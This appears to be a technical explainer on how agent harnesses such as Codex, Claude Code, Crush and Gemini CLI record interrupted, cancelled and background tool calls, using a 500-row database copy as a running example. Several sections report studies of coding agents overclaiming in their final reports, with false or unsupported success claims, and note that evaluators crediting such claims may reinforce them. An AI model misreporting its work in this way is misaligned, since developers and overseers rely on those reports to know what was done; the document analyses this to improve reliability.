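# How agent harnesses record interrupted, cancelled and background actions, and what this does to an agent's account of its own work

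## How a model knows what it has done

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model on its own only produces text. The software, called the harness, builds the model's input, runs the commands the model writes, passes the results back and stores a record of the session. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses for programming. People give an agent a task, leave, and return to a message in which the agent describes what it did.

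The accuracy of that message depends on the harness as well as the model, because the model has no memory of the session beyond the input it gets from the harness and the model's provider. That input is usually enough, since most commands run and return output that the model can describe. But when a user presses Stop, the harness kills a slow command, or part of the work continues in the background, the record of the action may be missing, partial or wrong, and the agent still has to describe what happened.

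### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic procedure in Codex. The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model reads before it produces its next output: standing instructions, tool descriptions, and the conversation history. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to perform an action such as running a shell command. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the outcome to the history as a tool result, and sends the whole history to the model again. The loop stops when the model replies without a tool call, and that reply goes to the user. Everything from the user's message to this reply is one turn.

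In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The model requests a test run, and three tests fail. It reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then writes "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." Tool results earlier in the context support both claims.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, find the same loop in most popular harnesses and write it formally. Let Iₜ be what the agent holds at step t, Rₜ the model's reply (counting its tool calls as part of it) and Eₜ the results of those calls. As long as everything fits, the next step starts from

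Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {Rₜ} ∪ Eₜ

The model writes Rₜ, so a call normally enters the history whatever happens to it afterwards. The harness writes Eₜ, so its design must specify in advance what to write when a call never returns properly. An identifier links each result to its call, and a call with no matching result is an orphaned call. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, proposes that every harness give each call exactly one result. Under this rule, the harness must write a stand-in, called a synthetic result, whenever the tool itself returned none.

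### What carries over between requests

The model starts each request from the supplied context. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation every time. The developer can write the model's earlier replies by hand, and the model has no separate memory to check them against. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer ways to keep the conversation on their own servers, but the model depends on that history just as much.

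Current models write out private reasoning before they reply, and providers can feed it back to them in encrypted form, so a model may have more to go on than the visible transcript. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models carry reasoning forward from earlier turns by default, but its earlier models did not. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar split between older and newer Claude models. Switching models mid-conversation can also lose the earlier reasoning, as when a user moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5. An agent may therefore no longer have its reasons for running a command. Even if it does, reasoning written before the command ran cannot record how the command ended.

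Compaction also makes the context smaller than the session. It replaces a long history with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes, so that work can continue within the maximum input size. The harness can keep the full transcript in storage, but as Tirmazi and colleagues point out, later requests carry only the summary, and the next compaction works from that. To test how much one deployed compaction service loses, they placed 15,000 items in the context, told the service that every later question would be about whether a given item was in the set, and got an error rate close to that of random guessing. Few sessions involve 15,000 arbitrary items, but checking whether a file has already been edited also means checking whether an item is in a set.

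The other feature is the subagent, a second model run that a main agent starts, with its own context, to do part of the work. In Claude Code, a subagent begins with a fresh conversation, and according to Anthropic's documentation, only its final response returns to the main agent, as a tool result. The main agent therefore receives no account of anything the subagent did but left out of that response.

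### World, log and context

The world, the log and the context can each differ from the others. The world is what happened, including which rows are in the database and which files changed. The log is the record that the harness or another system stores. The context is what the model reads.

The log can fail to match what happened because software often learns about an action only indirectly. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a network request that times out, so that the agent receives an error even though the server may have carried out the action. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, add that the action may still be under way. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) distinguishes the effect, which either occurred or did not,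 from "unknown", which describes the state of the observing program.

A log can also record success for an action that never happened. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 158 command-line invocations that prompt for an answer before acting. Most harnesses close a command's input when no terminal is attached, so the prompt gets no answer and the program falls back on a default. Of the 156 invocations with a valid outcome under closed input, 18 returned status 0, the conventional code for success, without doing what was requested. One of them, a command to clear out unused Docker data, removed nothing. An agent can therefore read its log correctly and still report success for work that was not done.

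The gap between the log and the model's context is often deliberate. *Scaling Managed Agents*, from Anthropic, describes a hosted service in which "The session is not Claude's context window". The session is an append-only log of everything that happened, and the harness can select from it or transform it before anything reaches the model. This design is sensible because the original remains recoverable, but a complete log is no evidence that the model had complete information. Judging an agent's account requires knowing what was in the context when the agent wrote it.

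### Self-reports and the people who read them

A self-report is an agent's statement about its own past actions. The most familiar kind is the final summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares these summaries with the log of tool calls, which the agent does not write. Across 5,851 real developer sessions, a summary referred to about one action in eleven, and a reader with only the summary could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Most of these omissions are harmless, because a summary that listed every file read would be useless. But the reader cannot tell from the summary whether a missing step was routine or was the one that failed.

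Readers rely on these summaries because checking the work directly is slow. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand off a task and come back to read the report, and later agents that continue the work in a fresh context with only such records to go on. Automated evaluators can also depend on the summaries. If an evaluator credits a claimed success without checking it, training on its scores may reinforce claiming success rather than doing the work.

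This reliance is risky. The same study found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 sampled reports (37%). *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from controlled runs that the final report is "not a reliable proxy" for execution. Interrupted actions may not account for much of this. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents later admitted were wrong, only 13 misstated whether or when an action had occurred or what it had changed. Most overstated the results of work the agents had actually done.

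### A command killed at row 312

Suppose a user asks an agent to copy 500 rows from one database table to an empty one. The agent runs a script that saves each row as it goes and prints a progress line after every hundred. Something kills the script when the destination table holds 312 rows. The last line it printed was "300 rows copied". What the model reads next depends on the harness. The wording varies, but four cases cover the main possibilities.

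| What the context holds after the tool call | An accurate report |
|---|---|
| No result | "I requested a copy of the 500 rows. No result came back, so I don't know whether it ran or how many rows it copied." |
| "Cancelled by user" | "The record shows that you cancelled the copy. I can't tell how many rows it had copied by then, if any." |
| "300 rows copied", and nothing else | "The last output was '300 rows copied', short of the 500. I have no sign that the script finished, and it may have got past 300." |
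| A statement that the command was killed and the outcome is unknown | "Something killed the script before it finished. I don't know how many rows it copied." |

None of these reports includes the number 312, because it isn't in any of the contexts. To get it, the agent has to make another tool call to count the rows in the destination table. It's worth counting them before anyone reruns the script, since a second run from the top could duplicate the 312 rows already there.

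The agent can make a different mistake in each context. With no result, the only number available is the 500 in the request, so the agent may report "500 rows copied" when it knows only that 500 were requested. If the result is "Cancelled by user", the agent may assume that nothing happened, although cancellation does not undo the rows already saved. If the harness also uses that phrase when a time limit kills the script, the agent will unknowingly blame the user for the timeout.

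The partial output is probably the most misleading of the four, because it looks like a finished result and was true when the script printed it. An agent could conclude that exactly 300 rows arrived, or that the source table had only 300. Even to conclude that at least 300 arrived, the agent has to know how the script works. If the script had saved all its rows in a single database transaction, the kill would have left the destination empty, and the same line would still be in the context.

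One can therefore check a report against what happened or against the agent's context, and the two checks may give different results. An overclaim is a self-report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. If an agent reports "All 500 rows copied" after a result showing that the command was killed and its outcome is unknown, it claims more than the record in its context supports. If the agent received no result at all, the same report is an unsupported guess. The mismatch alone does not show that either report is dishonest.

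### Other ways for an action to end

Being killed midway is one of many ways a tool call can end without either succeeding or plainly failing. Joshi's harness has 21 outcomes for a tool call, grouped into 13 classes. How often the in-between outcomes occur depends heavily on the set-up. In the *RECEIPT* study, Yang and colleagues counted calls that had timed out, had been killed, had been moved to the background or were still running when the harness checked. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public set of command-line tasks, these made up 6.0% of calls in harnesses that work through a terminal multiplexer, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, and appeared in more than half of all trials. In harnesses that use plain pipes, they made up 0.7% of calls.

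If the user or a permission rule blocks the copy before it starts, no rows move, and in Claude Code the model receives a rejection message as the tool result. However, some harnesses start read-only calls before the model has finished its reply. Joshi notes that if the harness then has to discard the reply, the model may receive a "not run" message for a read that did run.

Stopping an action midway leaves partial effects, as at row 312. A timeout is harder to interpret, because it records how long the harness waited and may reveal little about the action. The eight harnesses in the *RECEIPT* tests handle time limits differently. mini-SWE-agent kills the command after 30 seconds. Codex returns from the tool call after 10 seconds, but the command may still be running. Claude Code moves the command to the background after 120 seconds, and three of the eight have no limit. A command that "timed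 out" after 312 rows could therefore have stopped there or still be running.

Once the copy is in the background, the agent can accurately report only that it is still running, and has to check before saying more. Agents check often. In the logs of six developers, Yang and colleagues found 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still running.

The copy may also finish after the turn has ended. The agent's last message, "the copy is running in the background", was true when it was sent, but row 500 arrives ten minutes later. The log may have recorded this, but the context doesn't change until the harness adds a notice or the agent checks again. If the user asks the next morning how the copy went, the newest statement about it in the context may be the agent's own outdated message.

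## Code and documentation: interrupted and cancelled tool calls

Several model providers reject a conversation in which a tool call has no result, so a harness that stops a command partway usually has to write something in the result's place. That text becomes the agent's main evidence about the command.

### One result for every call

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* requires tool results to match the calls' identifiers and to come before any other text in the developer's next message. If a result is missing, Anthropic's API rejects the request with a 400 error, the standard web code for a malformed request. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* recommends returning one result for every call. Google's Gemini API similarly requires equal numbers of function calls and function responses, according to an error message that a user posted in *API Bug issues in Gemini CLI*.

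These checks cover only form. In Anthropic's format, a result's content and the flag that marks it as an error are both optional, so an empty result passes, as does any sentence the harness supplies.

An orphaned call can block a whole session. The harness resends the history with each request, so a call that makes one request fail will make later ones fail too, whatever the user types, until something repairs the history. For this reason, a model served through these interfaces seldom receives the "No result" case in the row-312 example and usually gets a synthetic result instead.

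### Two repairs

Until a patch in March 2026, Crush, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, could leave a cancelled tool call without a result in its history. If a user cancelled a call by pressing Esc twice, the next message would bring a 400 error. Chen (2026), in *fix: append error tool message when tool call is cancelled*, traced the fault to Crush using the same cancellation signal for saving messages as for the request to the model. Cancelling the request could therefore also cancel the write that should have recorded the cancellation. The patch ties these writes to a longer-lived signal, so the history gets a result even when the user stops the request midway.

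Chen also changed the text of the synthetic result from "Tool execution canceled by user" to "Error: user cancelled assistant tool calling", to show that the cancellation came during the tool-calling phase. Like "Cancelled by user" in the row-312 example, neither version shows how far the tool got. The new version is arguably vaguer, since cancelling "tool calling" could mean that the tool never started. Crush uses a separate text, "User denied permission", for calls that the user refuses in advance, so the agent can still tell a refusal from a cancellation.

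In OpenCode, another open-source coding agent, a synthetic result could appear even when nobody had cancelled anything. *fix(session): fix root causes and reconstruction of tool_use/tool_result mismatch* (altendky, 2026) reports that a tool's error could reach the harness before the harness had registered the call as running. OpenCode ignored errors for calls still in the "pending" state, so it dropped the error. Its clean-up code later closed the unfinished call with "Tool execution aborted" and an empty set of inputs.

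This happened to a file-writing call in a real session, and altendky reproduces the stored record. After a 96-second delay OpenCode retried, and a second write succeeded. But the harness had never recorded where the failed attempt ended, so it merged both attempts into one message, in an order that Anthropic's API rejects. A model reading this record can't tell what error stopped the first write or which file it was for. The first write had failed, but "Aborted" suggests that someone stopped it.

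The proposed repair would make OpenCode accept errors for pending calls, write the missing end-of-step record before a retry, and insert any boundary still missing when it builds a request from stored messages. The last change recovers sessions whose stored history is already damaged. Only the first change gives the model better information about what happened, while the other two make the history valid.

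### What "cancelled" leaves open

Besides leaving the outcome open, some default texts name a cause that the harness has not established.

LiteLLM is a software layer that translates requests between the formats of different model providers. Its *Message Sanitization for Tool Calling for anthropic models* describes an optional setting that fills in missing tool results for Claude. The inserted text begins "Tool execution skipped/interrupted by user" and adds that there is no result. LiteLLM inserts this text whenever a result is missing, and it lists network problems that made the client lose the result as one possible cause. A tool call could therefore have finished, and the model would still be told that the user had skipped or interrupted it.

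The same setting deletes results whose identifier matches no call. If a bug gives a result the wrong identifier, LiteLLM deletes that result and inserts the stand-in text where it should have been. The model then reads that the action was interrupted, although it succeeded and the harness had its output.

LiteLLM also repairs a copy of the messages and leaves the originals unchanged. Anyone who later audits the session from the stored messages will find an orphaned call but not the sentence the agent relied on when it wrote its report.

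The Eino agent framework, from the CloudWeGo project, has a more specific default placeholder. According to CloudWeGo, the placeholder text includes the words "was canceled - another message came in before it could be completed". That is probably the usual cause in a chat, but the text would be wrong after a crash. Developers can replace the default text with their own.

With Claude, advice such as counting the rows before rerunning the copy is better kept out of the synthetic tool result. Anthropic trains Claude to treat instructions inside tool results as potentially untrusted, since tool output can come from third parties. Its documentation recommends putting such instructions in a user message after the result or, on supported models, in a system message.

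### The Codex marker

OpenAI's Codex used to add a turn's items to the history only if the turn succeeded, so pressing Ctrl-C discarded everything from the turn, not just the outcome of the interrupted call. Ibrahim's *Handle cancelling/aborting while processing a turn* changed this so that tool calls could handle cancellation and the turn's items could reach the history. Ibrahim called the logic ad hoc and thought Codex should record each item as it arrived, but the structure of the code did not allow this.

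A further change, from early 2026, dealt with the interruption itself. *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns*, by Graika, jif-oai and Traut, explains that Codex sent a TurnAborted event to the client, the program that draws the user's screen, but added nothing to the model's history to show that the turn had been cut short. An older test suggests that Codex already recorded an interrupted call and its running time, so the history probably lacked only a record that the turn had been interrupted. Without that record, the model might resume or repeat earlier actions on the next turn. The example given is re-opening pull requests.

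Codex now adds an interruption marker, turn_aborted, to the history. It contains the turn's identifier, the reason "interrupted" and fixed guidance that the user interrupted the previous turn and the model should not continue or repeat that work unless the user explicitly asks. The guidance ends with a warning that if any tools or commands were aborted, "they may have partially executed; verify current state before retrying."

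For the row-312 copy, this marker is much better evidence than "cancelled by user". It accurately leaves the outcome open and points to the next step, which is to count the rows. But its text is the same whether the user interrupted a database copy or a paragraph of prose, and it doesn't identify the command that was running. In this version of the code, a turn that ends for any reason other than an interruption gets no marker.

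Model providers label each message with a role, such as user or assistant. Codex gives the marker the user role, although the user did not write it and the client doesn't display it. According to a comment in the code, the marker and the message describing the agent's working environment both carry state that later turns need but are "not user intent", so Codex does not treat either as the start of a new user turn. The model doesn't see that comment. It has only the opening tag and the third-person reference to "the user" as signs that the user did not type the marker.

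Codex adds the marker to the history, writes it to the session file and flushes the file, which forces any waiting text out to storage. It then sends TurnAborted to the client. This order matters because some clients re-read the session file as soon as that event arrives. If Codex sent the event first, they could load a history without the marker.

Graika and colleagues also made sure that the marker survives compaction. When Codex compacts a conversation, it keeps user messages alongside the summary but drops those it classifies as harness state, so the marker needed an exception. Their test compacts a history of one marker and one real user message, and checks that the marker is unchanged. Because that history contains no tool calls, the test doesn't cover whether the summary still includes the interrupted command. An agent could therefore be advised to verify but have no record of what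 to verify.

Another test starts a 60-second command, interrupts it about a tenth of a second later, sends a follow-up message and checks that the next request includes the marker. According to the change's description, there is a test that follow-up turns don't repeat side effects. But the test uses a mock server with scripted replies instead of a model, so it can only show that Codex delivers the warning, not whether a real model would heed it.

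*Codex.Events.TurnAborted*, a documentation page for the third-party library codex_sdk, lists TurnAborted as a legacy event. On the client side, an interrupted turn now ends with a TurnCompleted event whose status is "interrupted", so a logging program that checks only the event's name would count the turn as complete.

Codex has also added a hook for interruptions. A hook is a user's own script that the harness runs at a fixed point, for example to write a log entry. *Interrupt Hooks in Codex CLI v0.150.0* (2026) explains that the Stop hook fires only when a top-level turn completes normally. The new Interrupt hook fires once when the user cancels a top-level turn, before the prompt returns. A log that relied on Stop alone would have had no closing entry for interrupted turns.

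### Claude Code

Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code describe two similar changes to preserve partial replies. In June 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to keep the partial reply when a connection drops, where earlier versions showed the user a raw error. The following month, it made a similar change for server errors that occur after output has begun. Claude Code used to discard the partial reply in these cases, and now keeps it with a notice that the response is incomplete. The release notes do not include the wording of the notice or specify whether the model sees it as well as the user.

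Tool calls can also finish after the user has interrupted. Since 6 November 2026, Claude Code has run PostToolUse hooks, which follow a tool call, on calls that finish after a new message interrupts the turn, and it gives these hooks up to 10 seconds (Anthropic, 2026). The change implies that the hooks previously did not run, or did not run reliably, in that situation. An organisation that used them to log actions could therefore have missed some that completed.

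The same release added a setting that denies any call that would otherwise wait at a permission prompt. The action doesn't happen, but no person refused it, so an agent that reports "you declined this" would wrongly attribute the denial to the user.

Users can queue messages while an agent works, and some of these stay queued after the turn is interrupted. They will still run unless something cancels them first. claude_agent_sdk's *ClaudeAgentSDK.InterruptReceipt* describes a receipt, available from Claude Code 2.1.205, that lists these remaining messages for the client.

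Some cancellations don't come from the user. Claude can request several tools in one reply, and when one of these parallel calls failed, Claude Code has cancelled the remaining calls with the error "Sibling tool call errored". Suppose Claude requests edits to five files, and one fails because the text it was meant to replace has changed. The remaining edits are cancelled too, even though they don't involve that file, and Claude has to request them again.

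This text at least gives the true cause, but it omits whether the cancelled call had started. That hardly matters for a file edit, because Claude can read the file again. But if the call was a command to send an email or charge a card, retrying it without checking could send the email or charge the card twice.

### Gemini CLI, LangChain and OpenHands

Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, asks the user to confirm some tool calls. If the user refuses, the model receives "[Operation Cancelled] Reason: User denied execution." This is more informative than most cancellation texts, because the user refuses before the tool runs, so nothing has happened. The message does not include the user's reason for refusing.

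luckyrandom, in *feat(core): allow user feedback when cancelling a tool call*, proposed adding that reason to the result in April 2026. Without it, the model can read the refusal and try a slightly different command before the user has finished typing an explanation. An automated reviewer objected that unfiltered user text in the result creates a risk of prompt injection, in which text smuggled into the model's input acts as an instruction. That seems a strange worry about the user's own words, but the result might also pass through other software that supplies the "feedback".

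*fix(core): handle AbortError when ESC cancels tool execution* (PrasannaPal21, 2026) made Gemini CLI treat an abort error during a tool call as a normal cancellation. Pressing Esc during a web search used to produce a raw error trace, and now produces a message such as "Web search was cancelled." That is enough for a web search, but the change also covers tools in general. For a tool that writes data, it matters how far the tool got before it was cancelled, and the message leaves that out.

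Gemini CLI has also run tool calls after the user had stopped it. In version 0.47.0, a shell command that arrived from the model after the interrupt signal still ran and wrote its file, and the harness then sent the result to the model. The model's record was therefore accurate, but the user who pressed Ctrl-C had good reason to think the command had not run.

LangChain, a company that makes agent-building software, repairs mismatched tool calls and results much as LiteLLM does. Its deepagents package adds synthetic cancellation messages for calls with no result and removes results with no call. It checks for mismatches when the agent loop starts and again just before each request to the model, because a human's rejection during a resumed run can create a new mismatch in between.

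*fix(prebuilt): handle asyncio.CancelledError in ToolNode*, a proposed change to LangChain's LangGraph framework, addresses one way such gaps arise. LangGraph's error handler caught only Python's ordinary exceptions, which do not include the one that signals a cancelled task. A cancelled tool therefore produced no result message, and the next call to the model failed because the history was invalid. The proposed change catches the cancellation separately and writes an error result.

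OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has two kinds of error event. An AgentErrorEvent concerns one tool call, and OpenHands sends it to the model as a tool message so that the agent can react. A ConversationErrorEvent has a different purpose and visibility, so someone who finds an error in a log should check its type before assuming that the agent knew about it. OpenHands also lets a developer pause a conversation and resume it later. *Add documentation for conversation.interrupt() feature* describes a method that immediately cancels model calls in progress. A half-written model reply is much easier to handle than a half-finished tool call, because the reply has usually changed nothing outside the conversation.

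### Cancellation between separate programs

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard in which the harness acts as a client and the tool sits behind a server, often on another machine. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), the client can ask the server to cancel a request by sending a notice with the request's identifier and an optional reason. The notice may arrive after the server has done the work or even replied. The server may ignore the notice if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it.

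Once the client has cancelled, it should ignore any reply that arrives later. Suppose the server copies all 500 rows and replies while the cancellation notice is still in transit. The client then discards the one message that would have shown what happened. The rule is reasonable for a program that no longer needs the result, but it means that the harness can receive the true outcome without passing it to the agent.

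The cause of a cancellation can also get lost. The specification recommends cancelling a request that times out, so a cancellation notice without a reason could mean either that the user cancelled or that the server was too slow. On the protocol's web connection, the client cancels by closing the response stream, and the server must treat a disconnection as a cancellation. The server's log could then show a cancelled request when the client had only lost its network connection.

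Even a server that acts on a cancellation notice may leave the work partly done. In the Model Context Protocol's Ruby toolkit, the tool itself has to check whether the client has cancelled. The documentation's example checks before each item in a loop and stops if it finds a cancellation, which leaves the earlier items done. It then returns the text "Done" whether or not it finished the loop. The server shouldn't send that reply after a cancellation, but a developer who copied the example would still have no count of the items completed.

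The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification handles cancellation better for long-running tasks. It gives them their own cancel request, which returns the task's final state to the client.

### Speech the user never heard

Voice systems have a related problem with interrupted speech. OpenAI's Realtime API generates speech faster than the user's device can play it, so when the user talks over the model, the history may contain several sentences that the device never played. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* describes how truncation solves this by removing the unplayed part of the model's last reply from the conversation.

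Over some connections the server does this automatically because it manages the audio buffer. Over a WebSocket, the developer's program plays the audio, so it has to track how much it played and tell the server where to cut, for example after 1.5 seconds. If the program doesn't do this, the model will continue as though the user had heard everything.

When speech is cut short, the server deletes its transcript because it can't align the text precisely with the audio. OpenAI explains in its API reference that this ensures the context contains no words the user hasn't heard. The remaining record is faithful to the user's experience but omits text the model generated. That suits a conversation, where "what was that last thing?" should refer to the last thing the user heard. It would be a bad rule for actions, because a function call is a separate item in the conversation, and cutting the speech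 around it doesn't undo what it did.

### Pauses for approval

The interruptions described so far happen at times the harness doesn't control. When developers plan a pause, usually so that a person can approve a risky action, the harness can save its state first, which removes most of the ambiguity.

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, lets a developer's code raise an interrupt before a tool runs. The agent loop stops and returns a question to the user, who can answer in a later session if the developer has set up storage. If the user refuses, the model receives a message chosen by the developer, such as "User denied permission to delete files". The TypeScript version keeps results from calls that had already completed. It adds the model's calls and their results to the history only after the tools finish, so the history contains no call without a result in the meantime. In the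 Python version, parallel calls that need no approval still run while another call waits for it, rather than being cancelled.

Google's Genkit framework stores a paused turn as a snapshot. Genkit's *Agent interrupts* describes two ways to continue. The client can restart the tool, or it can respond with an answer that becomes the tool result without the tool running. Genkit checks the restart or response against the session history so that a client can't forge an answer to a call the model never made.

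Planned pauses can also mislead anyone reading the record. A paused Genkit turn has the status "completed", and only a separate field, the finish reason, shows that it was interrupted. In Genkit's Go version, a restarted tool runs again from the beginning, so a tool that changes something before asking for approval would make the change twice. A client's response to a paused call can also look exactly like real tool output. In one of Genkit's examples, the client answers a money-transfer call with the confirmation number "manual-approval". The model would read that as the output of a transfer, although the tool had made none. Money would have moved only if the client had transferred it some other way.

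### What the model reads after each event

Source code and documentation are good evidence of what a harness writes, at least for the version they describe, and a test can confirm that the text arrives in the next request. None of this shows how a model responds to the text. A model might read a bare "cancelled" and still check the database, or read the Codex warning and still rerun the copy. The unknowns below are therefore facts the text leaves out, which an agent may or may not discover with another tool call.

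| Harness or service | Event | What the model sees | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The user interrupts a turn | A marker warning that aborted tools "may have partially executed" | How far any running command got |
| Claude Code | Another call in a parallel batch fails | "Sibling tool call errored" | Whether this call had started |
| Crush | The user cancels a call | "Error: user cancelled assistant tool calling" | Whether the tool ran, and how far it got |
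| OpenCode, before the proposed fix | The harness drops a tool's error | "Tool execution aborted", with empty inputs | The real error and the original inputs |
| Gemini CLI | The user refuses a call | "[Operation Cancelled] Reason: User denied execution." | Why the user refused |
| LiteLLM, with repairs on | A result is missing for any reason | "Tool execution skipped/interrupted by user", with a note that there is no result | Whether the user did anything, and whether the tool finished |
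| Eino, default text | A result is missing | A statement that another message came in before the call could finish | Whether that was the cause, and how far the tool got |
| OpenAI Realtime API | The user talks over the model | The audio up to the cut, without a transcript | What the model had generated after the cut |
| Strands Agents | The user refuses approval | The developer's text, such as "User denied permission to delete files" | Why the user refused, unless the developer includes it |

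## Code and release notes: background commands and subagents

A tool call gets only one result. When an agent runs a command in the background, such as the 500-row copy, the harness immediately returns a message that the command is running as that result. The history is then valid but doesn't include the outcome, which has to arrive later in a separate message. The agent may have to write a report before that message arrives.

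### A background command from launch to output

A launch result shows only that a command started. It may not show who wanted the command in the background. Claude can ask for that itself, or Claude Code can move a command there when it reaches its time limit. Since September 2026, a user who sends an urgent message mid-turn also moves running tools to the background. Previously, the same key cancelled the turn. Inside a background subagent, Claude Code moves any shell command to the background after three minutes. In July, Anthropic reworded the message for commands that reach their time limit so that the model could tell a hang from a deliberate background launch. With the older wording, an agent could easily have described a stuck command as one it had chosen to leave running.

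If an agent has received no message about a background command since launching it, the agent is guessing when it says the command is still running. Claude Code itself may have stopped the command. Since June it has killed idle background shells when memory runs low. In late September Anthropic gave background commands a time limit, 30 minutes by default, and had Claude Code notify Claude when it stopped one. Three days later Anthropic restricted the limit to unattended sessions. How well an hour-old launch result supports the claim that a command is still running therefore depends on the version and settings.

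The command `claude -p` runs a prompt without an interactive session and prints the answer. According to claudekit, a site that summarises Claude Code updates, such a run could hang forever if a background command never exited. Since version 2.1.163, Claude Code has stopped background shells about five seconds after the final result, once the input closes. That is a reasonable fix, but if the final result is "The copy is running in the background", it stops being true about five seconds later, and Claude has no later turn in which to correct it.

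The completion notice is the first evidence that a command has ended, so an agent that has received it can report that the command finished. An exit status of 0 also shows that the program reported success, though the *RECEIPT* tests showed that the program can be wrong. The notice also has to identify the command. Since 9 November, Claude Code has shown Claude only the start and end of any command longer than 1,000 characters. This saves context, but the omitted middle of a long script could include the table's name.

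To say more, the agent has to read the output, which Claude Code stores in a file. Claude has used its ordinary file-reading tool for this since September, when Anthropic removed a dedicated tool. The file can also be wrong. Anthropic's release notes for *v2.1.203* (July 2026) describe a fault on Windows in which clearing the conversation permanently replaced a background task's output with an empty file. An agent looking there for the copy's progress lines would have found none, and might have concluded that the script never printed anything.

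### Tool calls that run as tasks

A harness gets little information about a shell command between its start and its exit. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol provides more for tools accessed through a server. It lets the server run a call as a task, with an identifier and one of five statuses: working, input_required, completed, failed or cancelled. The client can check the status at any time and collect the result when the task ends.

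The input_required status lets a task wait for an answer and shows why it is waiting. Some of the *RECEIPT* commands got no answer to a question and fell back on a default. "Completed" is also stronger evidence of success than a notice that a process ended, because a tool result flagged as an error should put the task in the failed state. That still depends on the tool flagging its errors correctly.

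A task marked "cancelled" may still run to completion. A server that accepts a cancellation must set that status before it replies, and the status stays the same even if the work finishes. If the 500-row copy ran as a task, all 500 rows could be copied even though the task was marked "cancelled". The agent could report that the client had cancelled the task, but it would still have to count the rows to find out how many were copied.

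Claude Code has supported these tasks in the terminal since 6 November 2026. When a server runs a call as a task, Claude Code immediately moves it to the background and gives Claude the result when it finishes. Anthropic does not specify in its release notes which intermediate statuses Claude sees. Developers can also make Claude Code wait inside the tool call. The call then returns a single result containing the outcome, so Claude does not have to report on the task while it is still running.

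Without tasks, Claude Code has to rely on time limits. Since July it has moved calls to these servers into the background after two minutes. In June it began aborting remote calls that get no response for five minutes, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.187*, a republished copy of Anthropic's notes. An agent that receives the resulting error can report that it got no response, but it can't conclude from the error that the action failed.

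A harness also can't determine from elapsed time that a call is slow because the server is waiting for a person. In October, Anthropic changed the error Claude receives when an unattended call times out while a server's question to the user is still open. The error now includes a notice that no answer came and an instruction not to repeat the call.

### What a parent sees of a subagent

When a subagent does the work, the main agent, or parent, still writes the report. The parent's only information about the work is the subagent's final message.

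Suppose the parent asks a subagent to check that the 500 copied rows match the originals. The subagent compares the first 100 and writes "The rows match." The parent has no copy of the query, so it can't see that 400 rows went unchecked. It could truthfully write "The subagent reports that the rows match", but "I checked all 500 rows" would misstate both who did the checking and how many rows were checked.

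The parent also has to wait for that message. Anthropic's *v2.1.198*, from 1 July 2026, made subagents run in the background by default, so the call that starts one returns at launch. Six days earlier, Anthropic had removed a line from the launch result telling Claude to "end your response", and Claude now keeps working on other tasks while it waits. Both changes make better use of Claude's time, but they also lengthen the period in which it may write to the user knowing only that a subagent has started.

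Subagents receive more information than they return. Since August, Claude has been able to start a fork, a subagent that inherits the parent's whole conversation. Subagents can also start their own subagents, with a default depth limit of three since late July, so the agent at the top may be passing on a summary of summaries.

Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.211* (2026) describes a new option that adds a subagent's text and reasoning to the output stream. Previously, a program running Claude Code without a terminal received only the subagent's final result. With the option on, someone auditing the session could find out that the comparison stopped at row 100.

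The parent could repeat the comparison, but its instructions discourage this. According to Tech Dev Notes, a third-party changelog, Anthropic tells Claude not to redo a subagent's searches while the subagent is running or re-derive its findings after it reports. This sensibly avoids duplicated work, but it means the parent often has no evidence of its own for "succeeded".

The table gives the strongest statement the parent can truthfully make as each piece of evidence arrives.

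| Latest evidence in the context | About the background copy | About the subagent checking the rows |
|---|---|---|
| Launch result | "I started the copy." | "I started a subagent to check the rows." |
| Nothing further | "I haven't had word that the copy has ended." | "The subagent hasn't reported back yet." |
| Completion notice | "The copy script has finished." | "The subagent has finished." |
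| Output file or final message | "The script's last line was '500 rows copied'." | "The subagent reports that the rows match." |
| The parent's own query | "The copy succeeded. The new table holds all 500 rows." | "The rows match. I compared all 500 myself." |

Other harnesses include more of this information in the returned data. In Codex's source code from early 2026, the parent agent starts a subagent with one tool and uses another to wait for its outcome. A "completed" status comes with the subagent's final message, and an "errored" status comes with the text of the error. If the wait times out before any subagent finishes, the parent gets a separate flag, so it can distinguish a slow subagent from a failed one.

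Gemini CLI's code from the same period returned a subagent's result as text, with a line above it giving the reason the run had ended. That line distinguished runs that reached their goal from runs that ran out of turns or time, which is useful when the text itself reads like a finished answer. In both harnesses, though, the status describes only how the run ended. A subagent that compared 100 rows and stopped of its own accord would count as completed in Codex and as having reached its goal in Gemini CLI, whether or not those rows were the whole task.

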